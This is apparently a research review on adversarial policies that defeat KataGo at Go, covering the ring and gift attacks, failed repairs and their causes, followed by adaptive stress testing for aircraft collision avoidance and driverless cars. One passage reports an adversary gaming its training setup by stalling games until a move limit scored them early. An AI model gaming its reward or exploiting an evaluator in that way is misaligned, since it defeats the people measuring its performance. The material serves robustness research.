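The curriculum for training against the patched KataGo had 28 stages. The first 11 used progressively stronger networks without search. The rest used the strongest network, with a search budget that rose from two visits per move to 131,072. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what KataGo's own training took. The resulting adversary captured large ring-shaped groups of KataGo's stones and no longer relied on passing. Its method became known as the cyclic attack.

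In a typical game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary's opening was so poor that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. Around move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary built a small group that a good player would consider dead. KataGo's stones surrounded it and eventually formed a ring. From move 74, the adversary took more than 100 moves to enclose the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move that a person with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the ring, which turned its huge lead into a defeat.

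The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of the matches below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The results against the original program show that this attack did not depend on the patch. The last two rows are less precise. With only 50 games, the true win rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be a serious weakness at that setting, which few people could use because each move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware.

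The adversary learned this method gradually. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. It still won almost no games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps it mostly attacked rings, but it did not win consistently against KataGo with search until around 500 million.

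### Why more search did not save KataGo

Gleave had predicted in 2020 that tree search would make this kind of attack much harder, and search did help KataGo. An expert player on Wang and colleagues' team reviewed ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary while using 1,600 visits per move, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. When the team gave KataGo 500,000 visits in those positions, its first choice was a winning move in eight of the ten.

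The adversary compensated for larger searches by setting deeper traps. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake in a sample of wins against weaker search, and 8.4 moves after it in wins against 10 million visits. KataGo's value head tends to misjudge these positions until just before the capture, so the search evaluates them correctly only if it follows lines of play that far, and each additional move makes those lines harder to find. The researchers gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move every time.

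The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits, and more search did not improve its play. A more accurate model of KataGo would have helped more. In five of the nine games it lost against KataGo with 1 million visits, the adversary had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. The researchers replayed those five positions with the recursive search, which found a winning move in each, sometimes after simulating only ten visits for KataGo. The 82% in the table therefore probably understates how vulnerable KataGo was.

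### A weaker player that wins

Both adversaries play Go badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games, and beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two others. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, KGS ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would beat the novice, so the results are not transitive.

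The comparison slightly disadvantages the adversary, because its search assumed that its human opponents would reply as KataGo would. Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling the humans better would have changed much, since the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo. It would have to be a far stronger player for general skill to explain its wins against KataGo.

The researchers also tested whether any strange play could beat KataGo. They wrote simple programs that played at random, filled in the edges of the board, moved in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge program, playing White, won almost half its games against the original KataGo without search, usually because of the extra points White receives. None of the programs worked well against the patched version, or against the original once it had four visits per move. Like the robot adversaries' postures,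 the cyclic attack is evidently much more specific than odd behaviour in general.

### Confident until the last moment

In the games it lost to the cyclic adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error in these predictions with the standard loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the value head gave to the actual result. An even guess gives a loss of 0.69, while 99% confidence in the wrong player gives 4.6. KataGo's loss stayed well above its normal self-play level until 40 or 50 moves before the end. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

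KataGo's confidence would therefore not work as an alarm. A system that alerted a human to help whenever KataGo's estimated chance of winning dropped would have done so too late in most of these games.

The researchers then looked for the source of the error inside the network. They prepared pairs of positions that differed only in one or two stones, which completed the ring in one position and broke it in the other. The change had almost no effect on the score, the best move or which groups were safe, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

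The network processes a position in a series of layers. The layers discussed here have 256 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was complete, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with one that had since trained on ring positions. They showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the ring was broken in both positions.

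This is good evidence that these channels respond to rings, but weaker evidence that they cause the mistake. The researchers examined only a few pairs. The original and retrained networks also began to diverge several layers before layer 26, so the error may arise earlier and only become visible there. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on these channels directly, which would test whether they cause the mistake. Wu suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once.

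### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the cyclic adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs with a similar design, Leela Zero (eight of 132 games, or 6.1%) and ELF OpenGo (five of 142, or 3.5%). In these games, its search was predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponents.

Even such low win rates are remarkable for a novice-level player. In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, another LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers calculates that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's best human would rank among the top 250 players. Wu adds there that he tried ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and that all three programs misjudged them badly. The adversary probably won so rarely because it was poor at luring unfamiliar opponents into the trap, not because they could recognise it.

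A human was better at adapting the method. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program on the server at the time. According to *Human games*, the project's collection of these records, he also captured a ring in the game he lost, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

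Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 a nine-stone handicap, which let the program start with nine stones on the board. A professional with that advantage would beat any opponent, human or computer, virtually every time. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program Fine Art.

In these games, Pelrine took a general idea from the adversary's play and applied it to new positions and to a different program. This shows that the adversary had done more than memorise a sequence of moves that confused one network. Without his games, the only evidence that several programs share the weakness would be 13 computer wins and some test positions.

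### Does this count as beating KataGo?

Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* treats Pelrine's result as one of the rare human wins since 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The essay that opens *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further, arguing that chess players routinely prepare with computers and nobody credits the computer with the win when the preparation works. Pelrine still had to understand the idea and carry it out in play.

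A critic in the discussion replies that the preparation was extreme. A program had used up to 14% as much computation as KataGo's training to search for a flaw in one opponent. If someone questioned a simulated copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and derived a winning trick from the answers, the critic would hesitate to say that this person had beaten Carlsen. KataGo also could not learn from its losses, whereas a human champion would surely have become suspicious of rings after a game or two.

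"Superhuman" can describe how well a program plays against ordinary opponents or how well it plays against the opponent most able to beat it. A match in July 2026 illustrates the first meaning. According to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026), Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that the stones were worth about 17 points and that KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move. Observers had thought that even one win would be a success for Shin.

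Shin, the best human player, needed two extra stones to beat KataGo in ordinary play, while Pelrine, an amateur who knew its weakness, could give it nine and still win. They played different versions, and KataGo had trained on ring positions in the meantime, so the two results do not measure the same network. But they make it hard to argue that Pelrine won through ordinary playing strength. The version he played was far from superhuman against an opponent who knew its weakness, even though KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play.

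Some researchers in game theory were unimpressed for another reason. *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* quotes one who said it was textbook material that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable players. The team answered that most of the machine learning experts they had consulted expected the attack to fail. Theory predicted that KataGo would have weaknesses, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go, but not that a novice-level player could exploit one in nearly every game or that the weakness would persist through millions of visits of search.

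Go programs already had well-known flaws. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn early. Wu wrote separate code to detect ladders in KataGo and fed the result to the network. A developer can only do this for a flaw that someone has already noticed. The researchers did not know that rings were a weakness until their adversary began attacking them, and as far as they know, nobody had exploited it in the years since KataGo's release.

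### What the attacker needed

Anyone who downloads KataGo has all the access this attack needs. But the developer of a closed program could hide its policy probabilities and limit how many games each user plays. The adversary would then have to learn to imitate the victim from its visible moves. Wang and colleagues expect this to take even more data in Go than the tens of millions of steps Bui and colleagues used for simulated robots.

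An attacker may be able to avoid that work by training against an open program and using the result on a closed one. Pelrine's wins against Leela Zero show that this can work well when a person applies the idea to the second program. The automated adversary's results suggest that direct transfer would be much less reliable. Both cases involved programs with similar networks and training, so they are weak evidence about a closed system built differently.

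At an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, training the final cyclic adversary would cost about $53,000, compared with roughly $500 for the final pass adversary. These figures exclude earlier experiments. Much of the cyclic adversary's cost came from the last stages of the curriculum, when KataGo was searching most deeply. After 1,206 GPU-days of training, a little over half the total, the cyclic adversary was already winning 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

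A company could easily afford this, but it would be expensive for a hobbyist. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists the amount of computation that tree search needs as a drawback of both this approach and the one that Timbers and colleagues used. It proposes a faster method, MADRID, which looks for situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. Such situations are useful for diagnosis, but an opponent can use them in an attack only if it can bring them about. The cyclic adversary had to do that from an empty board, against a program that chose half of the moves.

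Once someone has found the weakness, others can also exploit it without repeating the training. Pelrine needed the adversary's game records and his own skill, and later players could learn from his games or from videos. The main danger for a developer trying to find such a weakness first is stopping too early. A tester who gave up after 220 million training steps would have seen almost no wins against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and might have concluded that search was enough to protect it.

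## Trying to repair the Go program

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began to repair the program in December 2022, after the discovery of the cyclic attack. Ring-shaped groups seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so Wu had 0.08% of its self-play games start from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Online Go players then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. As Wu added these to the training, the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

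This form of adversarial training worked against the attack that had prompted it. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply after several hundred million training steps and eventually reached zero. But Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against a KataGo network from May 2023 that had been trained on rings for five months. The retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move.

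*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether any simple defence would hold against an attacker who retrains against it. The researchers expected Go to be one of the easier settings to defend, because KataGo is far stronger than people, its opponent has few legal moves each turn, and in a zero-sum game a defence against attacks need not make ordinary play worse. Amateurs can also learn to recognise a ring attack and stop it. The three defences tested were training on Wu's hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network.

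### What would count as a repair

Nobody can make a Go program completely unexploitable, so Tseng and colleagues set three more modest standards.

They call a program human-robust if it never loses through a mistake that a person would have avoided. To test this, they imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand control to a person of ordinary skill at any point in a game. The program fails if the person, without knowing what comes next, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result than the program. The observer chooses the moment because the person would otherwise need to foresee the program's mistakes. The word "intentionally" excludes cases where beginners stop an attack by accident because they like to capture stones that are already dead.

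The second standard, training-compute robustness, is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program $\pi$ and a tolerated win rate $p$, it is

$$\min_{\sigma}\; C(\sigma) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\sigma \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1 - p,$$

where $C(\sigma)$ is the computation needed to train the adversary $\sigma$, which may use no more computation per move than $\pi$ does. At $p = 0.5$ the answer is never more than the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because a copy of $\pi$ wins half its games. Any successful attack gives only an upper bound, since a cheaper one may exist.

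The third standard, inference-compute robustness, measures how much search a program needs to overcome an attack. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how much search the program needs to beat a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If it needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, search is not correcting the weakness efficiently.

### The gift attack

The researchers first attacked the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had received about three times as much ring practice as the one from May. They started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings, so that training might find a different kind of attack. They trained it for another 1,697 GPU-days, raising KataGo's search in stages from 4 to 512 visits per move.

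During training, the adversary also learned to exploit a flaw in the researchers' setup by prolonging games until they reached a move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that looked won but would be lost if play continued. When they counted games that reached the limit as losses, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. The share fell to zero once they penalized these games more than any normal defeat.

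The finished adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level. The attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position, to prevent endless games. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo lets it capture two stones, which wouldn't help KataGo even without the rule. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids it, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids.

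The adversary's win rate with this attack drops steeply once KataGo searches with more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with rings, reproduced the gift attack against KataGo without search, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. The researchers suggest that the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to play the gift, but not enough to find the consequences a few moves later. An adversary that can query KataGo's network can achieve that balance more precisely than a person can.

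### A bigger ring

The ring attack also still worked. Tseng and colleagues resumed training the 2023 cyclic adversary against a series of newer KataGo networks, and it won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. The researchers suspected that Wu's repair had left fewer weaknesses and forced the adversary into a narrow range of attacks.

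In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

The researchers then trained the 2023 cyclic adversary further, against the May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The ring in these games was longer and larger than before. The adversary was still improving when they stopped training, but games against a deeply searching KataGo had come to require too much compute.

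The new adversary also won 35% of games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary that had trained against that network for almost four times as long. Pelrine also found the larger ring easier to copy. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the narrow attack, but the larger ring worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The December network therefore had an easier weakness that its own adversary had missed. If an adversary always builds the same shape, that is poor evidence that few other attacks remain.

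### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repair used a small share of special games because he also cared about KataGo's ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness more weight in their second defence. They retrained the June 2022 network, the one first beaten by the cyclic attack, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze the retrained network and resumed training the adversary until it won again or reached its compute limit. They went through this cycle nine times, ending with an attack.

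The retrained networks quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but rarely reached 100%. They also kept winning against the earlier adversaries, probably because the training data still included games from every previous round. Each new adversary could usually beat the earlier networks as well.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, but in different ways. The second put a very large group inside the ring, while the ninth used a small diamond. The fourth, fifth and sixth first surrounded territory of their own, then let KataGo come in and complete the ring. The networks had to learn each variation largely from scratch, whereas a person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring is captured.

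The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Retraining also made the network somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits it lost 66% of its games against the network it started from, a gap of about 107 Elo points, though it was still clearly superhuman.

A real attacker would not have the eight intermediate networks to practise on, so the researchers also trained two adversaries against the final network alone. One started from an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned the ring attack. It still learned a ring attack, leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Its training took less than 5% as much computation as the defended network's. The other adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and learned to pass several times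 at the start of its games. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both had stopped improving by the end of training.

The nine rounds did make the program harder to attack from scratch when it searches deeply. But an evaluator who ran only these two attacks might have concluded that the program was safe at 4,096 visits, where the ninth adversary wins more than half its games. A flat training curve doesn't show that an attack has reached its limit, since the original cyclic adversary also improved late in its training. The researchers also couldn't predict which attacks would still work against deeper search. The ninth adversary, the larger-ring adversary and the two fresh ones all trained against the program at 1,024 visits or fewer, but only the first two remained effective at much higher visit counts.

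### Replacing the network

The other strong Go programs known to have the ring weakness use convolutional neural networks, as KataGo did. Golaxy and Fine Art probably do too, but their code is secret. In a convolutional layer, the values at each point on the board depend only on nearby points, so information needs many layers to travel from one side of a large ring to the other. Such a network might learn to judge groups piece by piece and never take account of the whole ring.

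Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and lets every patch draw on every other patch within a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and slightly above it with 65,536. A version with somewhat weaker settings won two of three games against professionals and lost the third after misplaying a difficult corner opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which Wu had also fixed by adding positions by hand.

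The original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a small convolutional network by the same method as a control. The retrained adversary beat that network too, so the weakness was not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in their training and stayed vulnerable as they grew stronger.

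A transformer with more than 16 layers might handle large rings better, but this one made the same mistake on an 11×11 board, which has far fewer points to process. In one position that Black was winning, it estimated White's chance of winning at 80% on average with 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly. Pelrine used a ring to beat the full-size program when it used 65,536 visits, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat this way.

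### Why finding attacks costs more than stopping them

The table gives the training cost of the main attacks, including the cost of any earlier adversary that each one started from.

| Program attacked | Adversary | Training (GPU-days) | Share of the program's training cost | Win rate (program's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Narrow ring | 4,476 | 13% | 65% (4,096) |
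| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 3,671 | 9% | 75% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 26% | 59% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, from pre-ring version | 1,401 | 5% | 81% (512) |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 2,632 | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The transformer's row differs mainly because the transformer was trained so briefly. For the other programs, training each adversary took far less compute than training its victim.

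*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, reports that attacking the defended programs took more computation than attacking the original KataGo. This is true of the ring attacks that still work when the program searches deeply. The larger-ring adversary needed 3,671 GPU-days in total to reach a 75% win rate at 4,096 visits, while the original adversary had reached 94% after 1,206. But someone who already had the 2023 adversary would have needed only the last 293 GPU-days, which would cost about $7,000 at $1 per GPU-hour.

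Stopping a known attack takes even less compute. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to retrain the victim and 5,114, or 18 times as much, to retrain the adversary. The first defence had made nearly all its gains after 14 GPU-days. A defender who already has the attack can show the victim thousands of games in which the same kind of mistake loses. The adversary has to find that mistake by trial and error and then learn to steer a strong opponent into it.

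The ratio of 18 depends on how the researchers ran this experiment. About 420 GPU-days of the attack compute went to one badly planned curriculum, and about 1,000 went to the ninth adversary, which no defence trained against. But the researchers stopped training several adversaries while they were still weak against deeper search, so a thorough attack in every round would have taken more compute.

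Even if defending against a known attack takes few resources, a developer who wants to stop unknown attacks must repeatedly find new ones and train the program against them, while an attacker needs only one that the developer missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. They propose developing faster ways to generate varied attacks, so that a program can train against many more of them, and training methods that let a program learn more from each one. They also suggest updating the program while attackers are still probing it, instead of keeping it fixed.

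### Why KataGo misjudges rings

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports Wu's early theory that KataGo had learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when it closes into a loop. Wu gives a similar example involving eyes in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A player can usually tell whether an eye is real from the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is normally false and gives no protection. In a looped shape called the two-headed dragon, both eyes look false by this rule, but the group is alive.

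The transformer also failed, so convolution isn't necessary for the mistake, though a convolutional network might easily learn local rules like these. Wu also gave KataGo a mechanism that combines information from the whole board within one layer, so access to distant points evidently doesn't ensure that a network uses them correctly.

The type of network may still affect how often the mistake happens. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network called ResTNet that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. They trained a ten-block version and an ordinary ten-block convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players. Each then played the original cyclic adversary 720 times, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the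 ordinary network and 24% against ResTNet.

ResTNet also predicted more accurately which player would end up owning the stones in a ring. The predictions run from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a confident prediction of the wrong owner has a squared error of 4. The average squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, a large improvement, but the network still misjudged many of the positions. An average of 1.07 could mean that it was confidently wrong about 27% of the stones and right about the rest, or that it was undecided about nearly all of them.

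Since both networks learned from the same games, the difference probably comes from their design. But the adversary was not trained against ResTNet, and retraining made the same adversary far more successful against the vision transformer. Ju and colleagues propose further tests with other adversarial strategies.

With convolution largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause. An agent that plays only itself may have little reason to explore unusual positions, so it can settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. The programs known to have the weakness were mostly trained this way, which fits the theory. But they are also all deep neural networks, and the researchers acknowledge that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally.

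The ResTNet experiment gives a reason to doubt that self-play is essential to the weakness. Its ordinary convolutional network learned from human games instead of self-play, and it still lost to the ring attack 70% of the time. The network was small, so it may have had other problems. But rings are rare in human games too, which suggests that the weakness depends on how rarely rings appear in the training games, regardless of who played them.

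Wu attributes the weakness to how rarely rings appear in self-play. Two groups racing to capture each other can differ in their liberties, the size of their eyes and whether a ko is involved, and a ring adds further variations, such as its own size and whether the group inside it is alive. Self-play produces enough ordinary races for the network to learn most of them, but very few with rings, and the network doesn't generalize well enough from one to the other. On this view, an adversary will find one or two of the many ring positions that the network misjudges and then stop looking because it is already winning, so a repair built from those positions will leave the network misjudging the others.

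The results fit this account well. Each repair stopped the known version of the attack, but the next adversary usually won with another kind of ring. The ninth adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. Although the two programs had practised on different sets of rings, some of the same mistakes had survived both repairs. The nine-round defence used 18% special games instead of a few tenths of a percent, and that didn't solve the problem either.

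Rarity doesn't explain why networks need so many examples. Go Magic quotes Wu as saying that people can often grasp the idea after only a few. Wu says that nobody really knows how to make a network reliable in these positions.

The gift attack has a different immediate cause. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stay the same when he changes the superko rule, so they don't account for a rule that decides the game. He points out that the choice of superko rule almost never matters, and that similar shapes occur in ordinary games, where the gift is harmless. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as safe and overgeneralizes. Older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, although the gift adversary was poor at luring other networks into them. Search corrects this mistake much sooner than it corrects the misjudgment of a ring because the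 mistake is only two or three moves deep.

### KataGo in 2026

In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released new networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis website AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. It doesn't report any tests on rings.

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he still expects that some combination of a large enough ring and unusual surroundings will defeat it, and he regards the underlying problem as unsolved.

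The new design alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness, given how the earlier vision transformer fared. But that program had never trained on hand-made ring positions, and it was weaker than a convolutional network with the same computing budget, while the 2026 networks are stronger. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on them. The most recent KataGo network with a published result of that kind dates from May 2024, so it is unknown how well the current program resists a newly trained adversary.

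## Searching for likely failures in aircraft and driverless cars

KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary through its own mistakes, from positions it could easily have won. But a driverless car may crash in a simulator without having made a mistake. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example, in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, of an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment. A sufficiently reckless driver can hit almost anyone this way, so an adversary rewarded for every crash can succeed by ramming its victim, which reveals very little about how well the victim drives.

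Traffic and aviation aren't zero-sum, since other drivers and pilots also want to avoid a collision. To learn something useful about a safety system, a tester has to look for failures that are likely to occur in service or that a better system would have avoided. A search for one kind may miss the other, because a likely failure can be unavoidable and an avoidable one can be extremely rare.

### Adaptive stress testing

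Lee and colleagues' method, adaptive stress testing, looks for likely failures. The victim runs in a simulator, and the adversary controls the disturbances, which can be anything random in the victim's surroundings, such as wind, sensor errors or the decisions of other pilots. A statistical model gives the probability $p(x \mid s)$ of each disturbance $x$ in state $s$. At each step the adversary receives the reward

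$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the simulation ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every step before the end.}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed reward of zero or more, and $d$ is the miss distance, such as the closest two aircraft came to each other. The miss distance lets the adversary learn before it has caused any failures, because a near miss scores better than a wide one. If the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ is large enough, causing a failure outweighs everything else in the reward. Among sequences that end in failure, the most probable then earns the highest reward, because adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

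Suppose that gusts of wind follow a bell curve and that a total push of four standard deviations over four steps is enough to cause a collision. A gust of $k$ standard deviations has a log-likelihood of $-k^2/2$, ignoring a constant term. Four gusts of one standard deviation add up to −2, while one gust of four standard deviations and three calm steps add up to −8. The adversary therefore chooses the four smaller gusts, which are $e^6$, or about 400, times as likely as the single large one.

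### Near-collisions in the ACAS X simulator

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the FAA was developing to warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them to climb or descend. They had only compiled versions of the prototypes and could not read their internal state, so their adversary chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, which determined the disturbances. It could return to any earlier situation by replaying the same seeds from the start. A tree search, similar in principle to KataGo's, selected which sequences of seeds to explore further.

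In these tests the disturbances were the pilots' choices of speed, turn and climb. A model based on radar records of American airspace determined how likely each choice was. The simulated pilots always followed ACAS X's instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

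The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst outcome, so these figures are not estimates of risk. In about 6 million randomly simulated encounters, a later prototype had fewer than two near-collisions per 10,000. Random simulation found no near-collisions in the two-aircraft encounters when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time as the tree search.

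Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on the delay before pilots responded. In one, ACAS X told the upper aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot responded, so it began its climb from below the other. Other failures occurred only when a pilot accelerated suddenly towards another aircraft just before passing it. ACAS X could guard against this by intervening earlier, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the advance warnings that make real pilots aware of nearby traffic.

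The most useful result came from encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave them all the same climb rate, so they drew closer horizontally without separating vertically. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it. The search found this design flaw without using their knowledge of it, which is some evidence that it can find unknown ones.

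Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails but its predecessor, TCAS, does not. They ran a simulator for each system from the same seeds and rewarded the adversary when ACAS X failed and TCAS stayed safe. This also helps to rule out unavoidable failures, since TCAS got through a very similar encounter safely. The two encounters are not always identical, because the same seed can produce different disturbances once the systems have given different instructions.

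From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. Several paths often began from the same position, so the number of starting positions is more informative. There were 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. These numbers are small, but they agree with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced near-collisions by 17% to 54%. In some of the encounters where ACAS X did worse, it had issued its instructions later than TCAS. Alerting later spares pilots unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

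### When the likely failure is the pedestrian's fault

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues then ran the search with two cars and two pedestrians and collected 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian moved too close to it.

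Although the search favoured likely disturbances, it still found cases of pedestrians walking into stationary cars, because its results are only as realistic as its model of people. The model based the likelihood of each movement mainly on how hard the pedestrian accelerated, and walking into a stationary car takes no unusual acceleration. A better model would also account for pedestrians looking where they are going.

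Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. One counted a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a set share of the time. They judged this by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that define a safe distance based on speeds, reaction times and braking limits, and specify how a car must respond when the gap is smaller than that. In most of the collisions found this way, the car had broken the rules for more than a quarter of the simulation. In one, it failed to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor errors, a problem that an engineer could address.

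The other change gave a larger reward for failures that differed from those already found. With the same amount of searching, the 25 failures included four in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed the first too closely. The other 15 were still the pedestrian's fault, so rewarding variety helps but does not remove the need to test who was to blame.

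Corso and colleagues warn that the settings a tester chooses for assigning blame affect which failures the search finds. They assumed a reaction time of zero because their simulated car had no delay. The victim was a simple formula for keeping a safe distance, so the experiment is better evidence about the search than about driverless cars.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) measures avoidability directly. It uses language models to generate dangerous traffic scenarios and reports the share of the resulting collisions that were avoidable by its own definition. In one setup, the share was 40% against the standard driver in the CARLA simulator and 84% against a learned driver. In another setup, it was 80% against the standard driver. Crash counts would therefore be hard to compare between studies, even if they used the same search method.

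### From finding crashes to estimating how often they happen

Engineers can fix a fault after seeing one example, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a car on the road also needs to know how often it will crash. Measuring that rate in ordinary traffic takes too long. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the crash rate of average American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles, so a tester would have to drive a car hundreds of millions of miles or more to show that it is equally safe.

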